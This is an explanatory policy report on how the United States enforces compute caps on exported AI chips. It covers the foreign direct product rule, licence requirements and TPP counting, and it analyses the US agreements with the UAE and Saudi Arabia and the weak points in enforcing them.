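# Enforcing Compute Caps on Exported AI Chips: Bilateral Agreements and Operator Licences

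## How US law follows an AI chip after it leaves the country

US export controls set which AI chips, the specialised chips used to train and run artificial intelligence, may be sold to which foreign buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Since 2022, the main stated purpose of the controls has been to hold back China's military modernisation and surveillance by denying it large amounts of computing power, or compute.

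Washington also wants to sell these chips to friendly countries. In May 2025, for example, it entered into a technology cooperation deal with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) that covers AI and semiconductors. A government can count shipments at its own border, but once the chips are in a data centre in Abu Dhabi, a limit on how much compute a country or company may have (a compute cap) depends on rules that apply in another country. It also depends on the company that runs the data centre (the operator) choosing to obey them. Whether a compute cap can be enforced, and whether conditions on operators could replace it, depends first on how far US law extends over a chip abroad.

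### Why a chip made in Taiwan falls under US rules

Congress gave BIS its main powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export takes an item out of the United States, and a reexport takes it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer happens within a single foreign country. In a policy statement on chips for AI training, BIS (2025) defined it as a change in end use or end user, so the item need not move. A data centre therefore makes a transfer if it sells its servers to another company in the same country, or if it keeps them but puts them to a different use. The transfer needs a licence only if BIS controls the new user or use.

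These powers apply only to items "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, the BIS rulebook. Goods made in the United States or shipped from it qualify. The H100, a processor that the American company Nvidia designs and has made in Taiwan, might reach the Gulf without ever entering the United States. Even so, it comes under the regulations through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to certain foreign-made goods produced using American technology.

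BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules* (2024) set a three-part test for advanced chips. First, the chip had to be the direct product of controlled US technology or software, or be made in a plant that was itself such a product or had a "major component" that was. A major component meant any equipment essential to production, including test equipment. Taiwanese chip factories rely on machines with American technology in them, so this part is easy to meet. Second, the chip had to fall in one of BIS's categories for advanced chips and the computers that contain them. Third, it had to be going to one of a list of countries, or to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo.

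The test no longer depends on a list of countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation best known for its caps on chips per country, extended the test to every destination in the world. BIS never enforced that rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but kept the worldwide reach, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This matters for the UAE because in July 2026 BIS moved the country into a favoured group that the 2024 version of the test did not cover. Under that version, a Taiwanese-made chip sent straight to an Emirati buyer would have fallen outside this part of US jurisdiction from the day the UAE's status improved.

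US law also binds later holders of the chip. The remote access rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese and certain other companies. The duty falls on whoever has the chip when its use changes, even a company that took no part in the original sale. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can therefore come to need a new authorisation. A supplier that ships without a licence has to warn the recipient of this.

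A chip in a data centre in Virginia has not been exported, so the remote access rule does not by its terms cover a Chinese company that rents compute there (National Law Review, 2026). It is less clear whether BIS has authority over rental abroad. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore reads the new rule as an apparent expansion of the agency's authority, and notes that BIS had lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers from Congress. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the control as "a logical extension of existing controls" on the chips themselves. The legal question is whether renting out a chip's time changes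 the chip's "end use" or merely sells a service. The agency's position is coherent on its own definition of a transfer, but its earlier advice gives opponents substantial grounds to challenge it.

### Licences, exceptions and country groups

A licence is BIS's permission for a specific transaction, covering particular goods, a particular recipient and a particular use. A licence condition is a term the holder must follow, such as a limit on quantity, a duty to report, or a bar on certain users. A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations, which an exporter can use without applying if the transaction fits its terms.

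BIS also announces in advance how it will review licence applications. Applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval and refusal under a presumption of denial, while case-by-case review carries no presumption either way. The review policy often matters more than the licence requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence but had a better chance of getting one.

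Country groups are lists that sort countries by type of risk or trust, and a country can be on several at once. Group A covers members of the international control regimes and other close partners, and A:5 is one of its most favoured lists. Group D covers countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for US arms embargoes. The UAE was in D:3 and D:4 until July 2026. During that time, for example, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to display a drone subject to missile-technology controls at a defence trade show there, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The exception became available once BIS took the UAE off both lists.

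Country Group D:5 matters most for AI chips. It contains 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cambodia and North Korea, and the chip rules treat Macau the same way. A company is a restricted-country company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, wherever its offices and data centres are.

### Measuring a chip

BIS classifies chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). Most AI computation consists of multiply-accumulates, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers it multiplies.

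The H100 performs at most about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers. Doubling that rate and multiplying by the bit length gives 15,832 (2 × 494.75 × 16), the figure National Law Review gives for the chip. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is halved, so the result is the same. Including the bit length prevents a manufacturer from making a chip look stronger or weaker by quoting its speed in a different number format.

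The measure is also crude because it relies on the manufacturer's claimed peak speed, which real workloads seldom reach, and ignores memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its memory is larger and faster, which helps when a company runs a big model for customers.

Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of a group of chips. A server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 127,000. A rack of 72 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, at roughly 36,000 each, has about 2.6 million.

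The controls cover chips above set levels of TPP and of performance density, which is TPP relative to the area of the chip. In October 2023 BIS put the main line for its top category at a TPP of 4,800, with a lower entry point for small, dense chips, so the H100 clears it more than three times over. The regulations identify goods by code, and three kinds of code recur in the legal texts:

- 3A090 is for the chips. Its ".a" paragraph holds the most powerful and ".b" a lesser tier, while ".c" is for high-bandwidth memory, which the remote access rule leaves out.
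- 4A090 is for computers and assemblies that contain such chips.
- The ".z" paragraphs catch products that have their place elsewhere in the list, as many servers do, but have a covered chip inside.

Exporters did not always find the last point obvious, so in June 2026 BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that its guidance on bare chips applied equally to servers built around them.

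### Who needs a licence in December 2026

Two main tests apply to the most powerful chips, and a supplier that fails either one needs a licence.

Whether a chip needs a licence depends partly on its destination. Licences are required for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that are not also in A:5 or A:6. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to these countries because it considers them to carry a higher than normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips end up in a place or with a user the law does not allow. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) puts the new total at about 45 countries, up from about 40. Recipients in the five added countries are exempt if they have a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, subject to reporting. Under a separate arrangement, chips going to the UAE normally need a licence, but BIS exempts Emirati government agencies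 and a short list of named companies.

The other test is where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. If that is in a restricted country, the supplier needs a licence to sell to the buyer anywhere outside the United States, even in countries where sales to other buyers need none.

| Buyer | Does the supplier need a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| German company, data centre in Frankfurt | No |
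| German subsidiary of a Chinese company, same city | Yes, because of the parent |
| Malaysian company, data centre in Johor | Yes, because of the destination |
| US cloud company, data centre in Johor | No, subject to monthly reports |
| Emirati company on the approved list | No |
| Emirati company not on the list | Yes, with a presumption of approval |

Each "no" in the table holds only if nothing else about the buyer or the use triggers a control. For example, the remote access rule applies worldwide once a data centre gives restricted-country companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence, also applies worldwide.

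For a year and a half before November 2026, the printed regulations differed from the rules BIS enforced. The AI Diffusion Rule had added a worldwide licence requirement to the regulations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the requirement, which stayed in the text. The same day, BIS warned that supplying chips to a foreign cloud provider could require a licence if the supplier knew that the provider would train AI models for restricted-country parties and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by declining to ask. BIS added that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for such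 training even if they had broken no rule.

The announcement left exporters asking whether the headquarters test had lapsed. BIS had introduced the test in November 2023, but the AI Diffusion Rule had moved it, for the most powerful chips, into the section that the agency now declined to enforce. On 31 May 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), BIS said that the test had applied throughout. It also said that genuine data centre operators need not stop using chips they already had, "until further notice". A foreign operator acting in good faith during that year could easily have misread the rules.

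| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| October 2022 | BIS first controls exports of advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the licence requirement to most of groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and adds the headquarters test. |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule introduces a worldwide licence requirement and country caps. |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. |
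| January 2026 | BIS moves applications for certain chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. |
| July 2026 | The UAE rule lets named recipients in the UAE receive chips without a licence. |
| November 2026 | The remote access rule covers large-scale rental to restricted-country companies, adds five countries to the licence list and rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. |

### Where a limit can sit

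The steps in this table apply the limit at different points. A limit on shipments to a country takes effect at export, when BIS grants or refuses the licence, the exporter declares the goods, and a customs officer can in principle stop them. The AI Diffusion Rule's country caps were meant to work this way, and the new licence requirement for Malaysia and the other four countries does. After delivery, BIS can refuse only later shipments.

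A limit on the operator starts when BIS approves a named company to receive chips and sets the terms. The UAE rule is the clearest example. Most of the enforcement happens over the following years inside the data centre, through the operator's own security and compliance staff and any officials or auditors who check on them. BIS's leverage over the operator is its power to withdraw the approval.

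The remote access rule limits the compute delivered to a customer and applies each time an operator signs or enlarges a rental contract. The operator's staff must find out who ultimately owns the customer, and the chip supplier must obtain evidence of those checks before selling. US officials may see none of this unless they ask for the records. Because the chips do not move, an inspector who visits the building could find every server in place while the operator was in breach.

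## How a compute cap is written and counted

BIS has written numerical limits on chip exports in two different ways. The AI Diffusion Rule set ceilings in TPP for countries, customers and data-centre companies. BIS never enforced them, but they are still the most detailed compute caps the United States has drafted. In January 2026, BIS limited sales of Nvidia's H200 to China based on the volume sold in the United States, and that limit is in force.

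### The ceilings in the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), did not cap chip purchases by companies from 18 close allies, such as Japan and Germany, for use within that group. Licence applications for exports to Macau and countries under a US arms embargo still faced a presumption of denial. The country caps applied to the rest of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, the Gulf states and 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

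BIS gave each of these countries 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027 combined. Licence applications had a presumption of approval up to that total and faced a policy of denial above it. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allocation comes to 49,899 chips. A White House summary from the day of the rule's release put the figure at 50,000.

BIS could, at its discretion, raise a country's allocation by up to 100%, to 1.58 billion TPP, if the country's government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The rule's list of countries that had given such assurances was empty on publication day.

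Under a separate allowance for small buyers, any company outside the embargoed countries could receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS counted by ultimate parent, so a corporate group could not multiply its allowance through subsidiaries. These purchases did not count against the country's total, and BIS set no limit on how many customers could make them. If thirty customers in one country had bought their full allowance in a single year, they would have received 807 million TPP, more than the country's allocation for all three years.

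Large data-centre companies could apply for approved status, a form of operator licence. One version covered a single host country and was open to companies from anywhere outside the group of embargoed countries. Its ceiling on installed chips rose quarterly from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS chose these figures to keep each company roughly 12 months behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need. Several companies could hold this status in one country, each with its own ceiling, and none of their chips counted against the country's cap of 790 million TPP.

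The other version, for companies from the United States and the 18 allies, set limits as shares of a company's total AI computing power. A company could place at most 25% outside the allied group and at most 7% in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. A company that owned the equivalent of four million H100s could therefore have put 280,000 of them in one Gulf state, and 70,000 more for every million it added at home.

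The 790 million TPP "country cap" applied only to buyers who wanted a lot of chips and had not gone through BIS's vetting, so it did not limit a country's total. In 2027, a country with two approved national operators could have held 10.9 billion TPP, nearly 14 times its allocation, not counting American cloud companies or small buyers.

### Keeping the running total

BIS planned to track each country's total by adding up the TPP it had licensed, and to publish the progress on its website. An exporter had to file a separate licence application for each capped country, attach a purchase order or firm contract, and state the aggregate TPP of the chips. BIS would generally license only the quantity on the order, and for one year instead of the usual four. These terms made it hard for a seller to reserve part of a country's allocation for customers it did not yet have.

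The rule called the allocation an "installed base", but its tally would have counted chips licensed for export from 2025 onward, not all the chips actually in the country. The tally would have risen when BIS granted a licence, whether or not the chips ever shipped, and the provision on counting had no step for subtracting licences that expired unused.

Subtracting retired chips raised the same problem. In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that chips lost to damage, failure or resale would stop counting towards a country's allocation. The binding text allowed this only for approved national operators, who had to report their chips, including losses, for each facility twice a year. Ordinary licence holders did not have to file such reports. BIS could have required reports as a licence condition, but otherwise it would have had no regular figures to subtract.

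One passage of the introduction also conflicted with the binding text on how to count licensed TPP over time. Under that passage, BIS would total the TPP licensed "in a given calendar year", whereas under the binding text it would keep a cumulative total from 2025. The yearly count would have let a country receive 2.37 billion TPP over the period, three times as much as the cumulative count. The binding text would normally prevail, and other passages of the introduction agree with it, so the yearly wording was probably a drafting error.

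BIS wrote that counting towards the cap would begin on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 15 May. A shipment to Singapore in February needed no licence, so a tally of licences would have missed it. Any buyer who expected the cap to limit its purchases had four months to stock up.

For small buyers, BIS relied on a signed statement. The customer certified that it had not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year, but the prescribed wording did not require it to state how much it had received. A company that had already bought 20 million TPP could sign truthfully, order 20 million more and exceed the limit. Exporters had to notify BIS separately of any shipment of about 3.2 million TPP (some 200 H100s) or more, and customers had to report when they reached the limit. If a buyer ordered in smaller lots and did not report reaching the limit, BIS would have had only certificates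 that gave no quantities.

A second draft could fix most of these faults. The harder problem is that the system recorded transactions when they were approved, and BIS could not have told from the country tally where the chips were a year later.

### Half of American sales: the H200 limit

The January 2026 change to the review of chip exports to China added a volume condition for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. In the introduction to the rule, BIS limits the number of chips shipped to China and Macau to 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. The binding text applies the limit to aggregate TPP, counted from the day the chip first shipped to American customers until the date of the application. The two versions give the same result for a single model, since every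 H200, for example, has the same TPP. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats the limit as applying to each model separately.

The rule does not state its ceiling as an absolute number, so analysts have estimated one. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* starts from American sales of a little under two million H200s and MI325Xs (AMD's comparable chip) in the previous year and estimates a ceiling of about 890,000 for China. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026) puts the maximum at one million, about four times what China could make domestically this year after adjusting for computing power.

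At the H200's 15,832 TPP, 890,000 chips come to 14 billion TPP, almost 18 times what the AI Diffusion Rule allotted to a country such as Poland for three years. The comparison is a little unfair, since BIS must still approve each sale to China and Polish buyers had other routes. But it shows that a percentage cap can allow a very large total when no one has to state that total.

The limit for China also rises as long as Americans keep buying H200s. Once they switch to newer chips and US sales of the H200 end, the limit stops rising. It never shrinks, because the count is cumulative and does not subtract chips that either side retires.

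Exports to China are the easier half of the sum to check, because customs declarations supply a count. The more lenient review applies only to exports from the United States, and a US laboratory must test every shipment first, so an H200 made in Taiwan has to enter and leave the United States through customs. The laboratory's tests confirm the chips' specifications and can be done on a sample, so they don't necessarily provide a count.

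BIS relies on the applicant for evidence of American sales, which it promises to check "routinely" by methods of its choosing. Nvidia knows its own sales, but a server maker applying to export H200s would know only how many it had sold itself, while the limit appears to cover all exports of the product, regardless of who exports them. The applicant must also show that the American sales were for end use in the United States, but a manufacturer cannot always tell where a distributor's customer installs a server.

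The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls the rule's safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable". That seems too harsh for the volume limit, because the main seller is an American company whose sales records BIS can demand. CNAS's point about discretion is stronger, because the administration can change the rule at any time or approve exports above the threshold. An application that fails the 50% test goes back to a presumption of denial, which BIS can overcome. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) expects the result to depend on the administration's attitude, since faithful implementation would probably block most or all exports and loose implementation would address none of the security concerns.

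### Chips or TPP

A cap can count chips or computing power, and the choice matters more with each new generation of hardware. The table converts the AI Diffusion Rule's ceilings into H100s, B200s and B300s. National Law Review puts the B300 at about 54,000 TPP, 50% more than the B200.

| Ceiling | TPP | H100s | B200s | B300s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One customer, per year, no licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 500 |
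| One country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 14,600 |
| One country with security assurances (maximum) | 1,580 million | 99,800 | 43,900 | 29,300 |
| One approved national operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 | 11,700 |
| One approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 | 140,700 | 93,800 |

The White House expressed the country cap as 50,000 "advanced" chips. If BIS had written that number into the regulation, a country could have filled the cap with B300s and reached 2.7 billion TPP, more than three times what the drafters intended.

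A promise counted in chips can also come to allow more compute as chips improve. Press reports of the 2025 deal with the UAE mentioned 500,000 advanced chips a year. If these were all H100s, they would total 7.9 billion TPP a year, about ten times the AI Diffusion Rule's three-year country allocation. If they were all B300s, at 54,000 TPP each, they would total 27 billion, or 34 times the allocation. Switching to the newer Nvidia chip would more than triple the compute without either government renegotiating the deal.

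A fixed cap in TPP has the opposite fault. Buyers' needs keep growing while the cap stays the same, so a ceiling that looks generous in its first year can be tight by its third. BIS's own figures show how fast it expected this to happen. It pegged its ceiling for an approved national operator to the growth of the largest training clusters, and that ceiling rose eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country allocation stayed the same. At the start of 2025 a country could have more compute under ordinary licences than an approved company could, but by 2027 it would have less than a sixth as much. From the second quarter of 2026, the company's ceiling went up by 791 million TPP every quarter, slightly more than the country's allocation for all three years.

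That may have been deliberate, since BIS wanted to push large buyers towards approved status. It also planned to review the allocations every year for the period after 2027. But when a cap has to be revised every year, each capped government will negotiate for more every year. The 12 million TPP threshold in the remote access rule is also fixed and will tighten in the same way unless BIS raises it.

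Drafters could try to avoid both faults with a rising schedule, as BIS did for operators, but a schedule is a forecast and can be wrong in either direction. They could instead use a share, like the 7% rule or the 50% limit on H200s, which adjusts as the total changes but requires a reliable figure for that total. The unit is easy to get right. An agreement can state its ceiling in TPP, because an inspector can count servers, note the model and calculate the TPP by multiplication. If the agreement states only a number of chips, it should at least name the models.

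### What the total leaves out

The AI Diffusion Rule set the small-buyer allowance as a flow, a yearly amount that started afresh each January, and the operator ceilings as a stock, the chips installed at a given moment. A flow limit is easier to enforce at the border, because officials only have to add up deliveries. But a company's ability to train a large model depends on how many chips it can link together at once, which is a stock. A customer that used its yearly allowance of 26.9 million TPP for three years would own about 81 million, and over the same period 500,000 chips a year would add up to 1.5 million.

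Calculating the stock of chips from deliveries requires subtracting those that have broken or been resold. Broken chips are simple to subtract in principle. Resold chips are harder, because BIS let an approved operator remove them from its total even though someone else was still using them. BIS tried to close this gap by requiring operators to have verifiable disposal procedures, so that old chips could not help anyone exceed a cap. If the buyer of a used server is in another country, the seller's total falls, but the other country's total rises only if someone applies for a licence.

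Purchases through third countries have a similar effect. BIS would have counted each chip against the cap of the destination named on the licence. The allied group included ten EU members, and goods cross the EU's internal borders without customs checks. A distributor could buy chips freely in Germany and truck them to a data centre in Poland. US law would require BIS's permission for the transfer, and the German buyer would have signed a promise not to make it without that permission, but no customs officer would record it.

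The buyer's nationality can be just as hard to determine. Quartz (2026) discussed whether Chinese AI companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule. A subsidiary that hid its parent company would have looked like a local buyer, and its chips would have counted as Malaysia's.

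A British company's AI chip made in Taiwan would have counted towards the cap, because the foreign direct product rule covered it. A Chinese chip might fall under US jurisdiction for the same reason, but nobody selling Huawei's Ascend processors to a Gulf data centre is likely to ask BIS for a licence. When BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, it issued guidance stating that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Whatever the legal merits of that guidance, a country could fill its American allocation and add Chinese chips without changing BIS's tally. Approved operators had to show that they did not depend on advanced chips from embargoed countries, but the country allocation had no such condition.

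The definition of TPP also introduces some distortions. Under the technical note reprinted by Gomsa (2026), a customs broker, a chip that supports several number formats is rated at its highest value. An unusually fast 4-bit mode therefore sets the chip's whole rating, even if its owner trains models in 16-bit arithmetic instead. The note also counts only dense calculations, in which the chip processes every number, so TPP leaves out the time some chips save by skipping zeros.

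The larger omission is still memory, which is why CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Nvidia's chips on memory bandwidth as well as TPP. In January 2026, BIS added a bandwidth ceiling to its rules on which chips could go to China, but it still measured the quantity allowed in TPP alone.

A TPP cap limits hardware but does not count improvements in software. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in the AI Diffusion Rule that better algorithms had let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. An operator that stays under its cap for three years can therefore train a much stronger model at the end than at the beginning, so what the capped hardware can achieve has to be estimated again every year or so.

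### What caps that never applied can teach

The country caps produced no evidence about compliance because they were never in force. No country reached its allocation, BIS refused no licence for exceeding one, and nobody had reason to evade the caps.

The rule was withdrawn for reasons that had little to do with counting. In ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the Commerce Department complained that it burdened companies. Nvidia and AMD argued that the caps could push countries towards Chinese suppliers, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that 120 nations had learned they might not be able to rely on American AI. The European Commission objected to "second-tier status" for EU members. Companies and governments raised these objections before the compliance date, so the caps strained diplomatic relations even though they never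 stopped a shipment.

Under the rule as drafted, BIS could have kept a reasonable tally of what it licensed, because exporters need its permission and have to file the orders. It had no comparable way to know what was installed in a country outside the approved data centres. Where it wanted that figure, it had to get it from the operators, through chip inventories, disposal records and access for inspectors. Even the most ambitious shipment limit the United States has written relied on operator conditions for its largest quantities.

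## What a government-to-government agreement binds

Unlike BIS or a chip buyer, a host government can stop a truck at its own border, send police into a data centre and prosecute the people who run it. The obvious way to make a limit hold after the chips arrive is to get that government to promise to enforce it. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, such a promise could have doubled a country's chip allocation. The Trump administration has instead negotiated country by country, announcing AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia and signing a trade agreement with Malaysia that has a clause on export controls.

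### The UAE deal: official promises and reported numbers

The American and Emirati presidents announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. Neither government appears to have published the full text, so outsiders must infer its terms from official summaries and press reports.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the visit lists the UAE's main promises. The UAE agreed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also agreed to bring its national security regulations further into line with American ones, including "strong protections" against the diversion of US technology.

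The US Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) adds a promise that the two governments will work together on know-your-customer checks, in which an operator finds out who its customers are, who owns them and what they do with the compute. The deal also includes a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, whose compute Commerce described as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

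The United States promised less in public. In the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), it promises to "facilitate deeper technology cooperation", starting with the campus's first gigawatt. Both governments would make it easier for Emirati funds to invest in the United States and, within 30 days, set up a working group to carry out the deal and monitor progress.

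These summaries do not state how many chips the UAE may buy. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story, noted that the White House and Commerce statements did not mention greater chip access, which the UAE had been seeking. The well-known figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from two unnamed sources in another Reuters story, which Malay Mail carried on the day of the announcement. They said the arrangement would run from 2025 to at least 2027 and perhaps to 2030, with a fifth of the chips, 100,000 a year, going to G42, the state-backed Emirati company building the campus, and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle.

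The sources described a draft that could still change. One said a working group would later define an "advanced" chip and settle the security requirements. If that is right, the presidents announced the deal before their officials had agreed which chips counted toward the quota or how the UAE would protect them.

The reported and official versions also differ on the matching investment. Reuters' sources said that G42 had to build a similar facility in the United States for each one it built in the UAE. Under the White House's wording, the UAE can meet the commitment by financing data centres, which might include projects that American companies would have built anyway.

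It is also unclear whether 500,000 is a ceiling on what the UAE may import or a quantity that Washington undertook to approve, because the reports describe it as permission to import that many. A ceiling would cap one country's compute, while an undertaking would commit the United States to keep shipping and give the UAE grounds to complain whenever BIS held back a licence.

### From approval to delivery

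BIS issued the first licences under the deal in autumn 2025. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department announced approvals for G42 and for Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

If each chip is a single B300 processor, rated at 54,000 TPP, 35,000 chips come to 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to the whole country for three years. The total could be twice as high, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two such processors, and Commerce did not specify which it was counting.

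The 35,000 approved chips were few relative to the size of the campus, and about a third of what G42 would reportedly get each year. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in January 2026 that a gigawatt of capacity needs roughly 500,000 chips. At that ratio, the approved chips would fill about 7% of a gigawatt, and the campus's first 200 megawatts would need about 100,000. To fill those 200 megawatts, BIS would have to approve many more chips for G42, or American companies would have to bring in their own.

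The chips took almost six months to arrive. In January, Il Denaro's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* quoted G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as expecting the first batch within two months, mainly from Nvidia, AMD and the American chip maker Cerebras. The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that the Emirati ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that a first batch had arrived, but did not give a number. Ata's Gulf News report, *Al Otaiba*, adds that the ambassador expected further deliveries in the coming months and the first 200 megawatts to start running "very soon".

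The UAE therefore waited almost a year after the political agreement for that first batch. During that time it had an approved buyer and a building site, but BIS still controlled the pace of exports. In July 2026 BIS gave up part of that control when the UAE rule let named recipients receive chips without a licence.

### Saudi Arabia's text

The published Saudi statement is even less detailed. The two governments' *Joint Statement* (2025) on a Strategic AI Partnership, dated 19 November 2025, is a few paragraphs long. The partnership covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications, infrastructure, training and investment, and uses the kingdom's land and energy. The statement contains no quantity of chips, no promise to prevent diversion, and no provisions on inspection or on what happens if either side fails to deliver.

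The only assurance appears in an American summary, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Saudi Arabia, which describes an AI memorandum of understanding that gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". Kelley reported in *U.S. and Saudi Arabia Commit to New AI Agreement* that the White House had no further details when asked.

The two governments may have signed two documents, or one document under two names. Kelley dates the announcement of the memorandum to Tuesday 18 November, while Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) reports that the foreign ministers signed the partnership the next day. Either way, Saudi Arabia has made no detailed public promise about chips that anyone could hold it to.

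### Does any of it bind?

Under international law, an agreement between governments binds them if they intended it to. Lawyers judge that intention mainly from the wording. "Shall", a clause on entry into force and a procedure for disputes suggest a binding agreement, while "will" and "intends to" suggest a political one. Nobody can apply this test properly to the UAE and Saudi deals without their texts. The summaries use "framework", "partnership" and "memorandum of understanding", which governments often choose when they don't want to be legally bound, but they also refer to "commitments" and "guarantees". Neither government has shown the public a binding obligation, though the full texts may contain one.

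Even a binding promise to prevent diversion would be hard to enforce without a right to inspect the data centre and a penalty for breach. The public summaries of the UAE deal contain neither. The nearest thing to an inspection right is a monitoring system that G42 is piloting. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, it tracks every workload on a cluster cryptographically and gives American partners a live view of who is using the chips. But Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, called it "a voluntary framework". If it is voluntary, G42 could switch it off without breaking a promise to Washington, unless BIS has made it a condition of a licence.

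The embassy also cites a 2024 "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" with binding standards on cybersecurity and export controls. Despite its name, the agreement accompanies Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, and the embassy presents it as the anchor of the two companies' partnership. Both governments were closely consulted.

A licence, however, is binding. The November approvals depend on G42 and Humain meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS said it would monitor compliance. Outsiders cannot judge how rigorous the requirements are. Hawkins reported in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe the conditions. In January, Xiao mentioned safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access, which G42 had already put in place. Soliman urged Commerce to publish the requirements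 so that chip makers and operators would know what to build.

BIS described the UAE rule as "consistent with" the May 2025 deal but cited the Export Control Reform Act as its legal authority, so the rule does not legally depend on the agreement. BIS issued it without public notice or comment, and could presumably narrow it the same way. The Federal Register text also refers to a BIS export control officer stationed in the UAE who works with local authorities. The host government's goodwill matters most for this officer's work, because an American official has no police powers in Abu Dhabi.

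The UAE is unusual because its government and its main operator overlap. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, is the national security adviser and chairs both G42 and the state's AI council. If he wants G42 to comply, it probably will, and quickly. If G42 broke the rules with his approval, Emirati officials would have to investigate one of the most powerful men in the country. Because he holds senior positions in both, the government's promise adds less to G42's own.

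American pressure on G42 has worked before without a treaty. Reuters reported that, well before May 2025, the company had begun removing Chinese hardware and selling Chinese investments under US pressure because it wanted American chips. *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (Hussain, 2026) suggests making that bargain explicit by tying each year's imports to the UAE's record on previous years' imports, with location tracking and a status report for each shipment.

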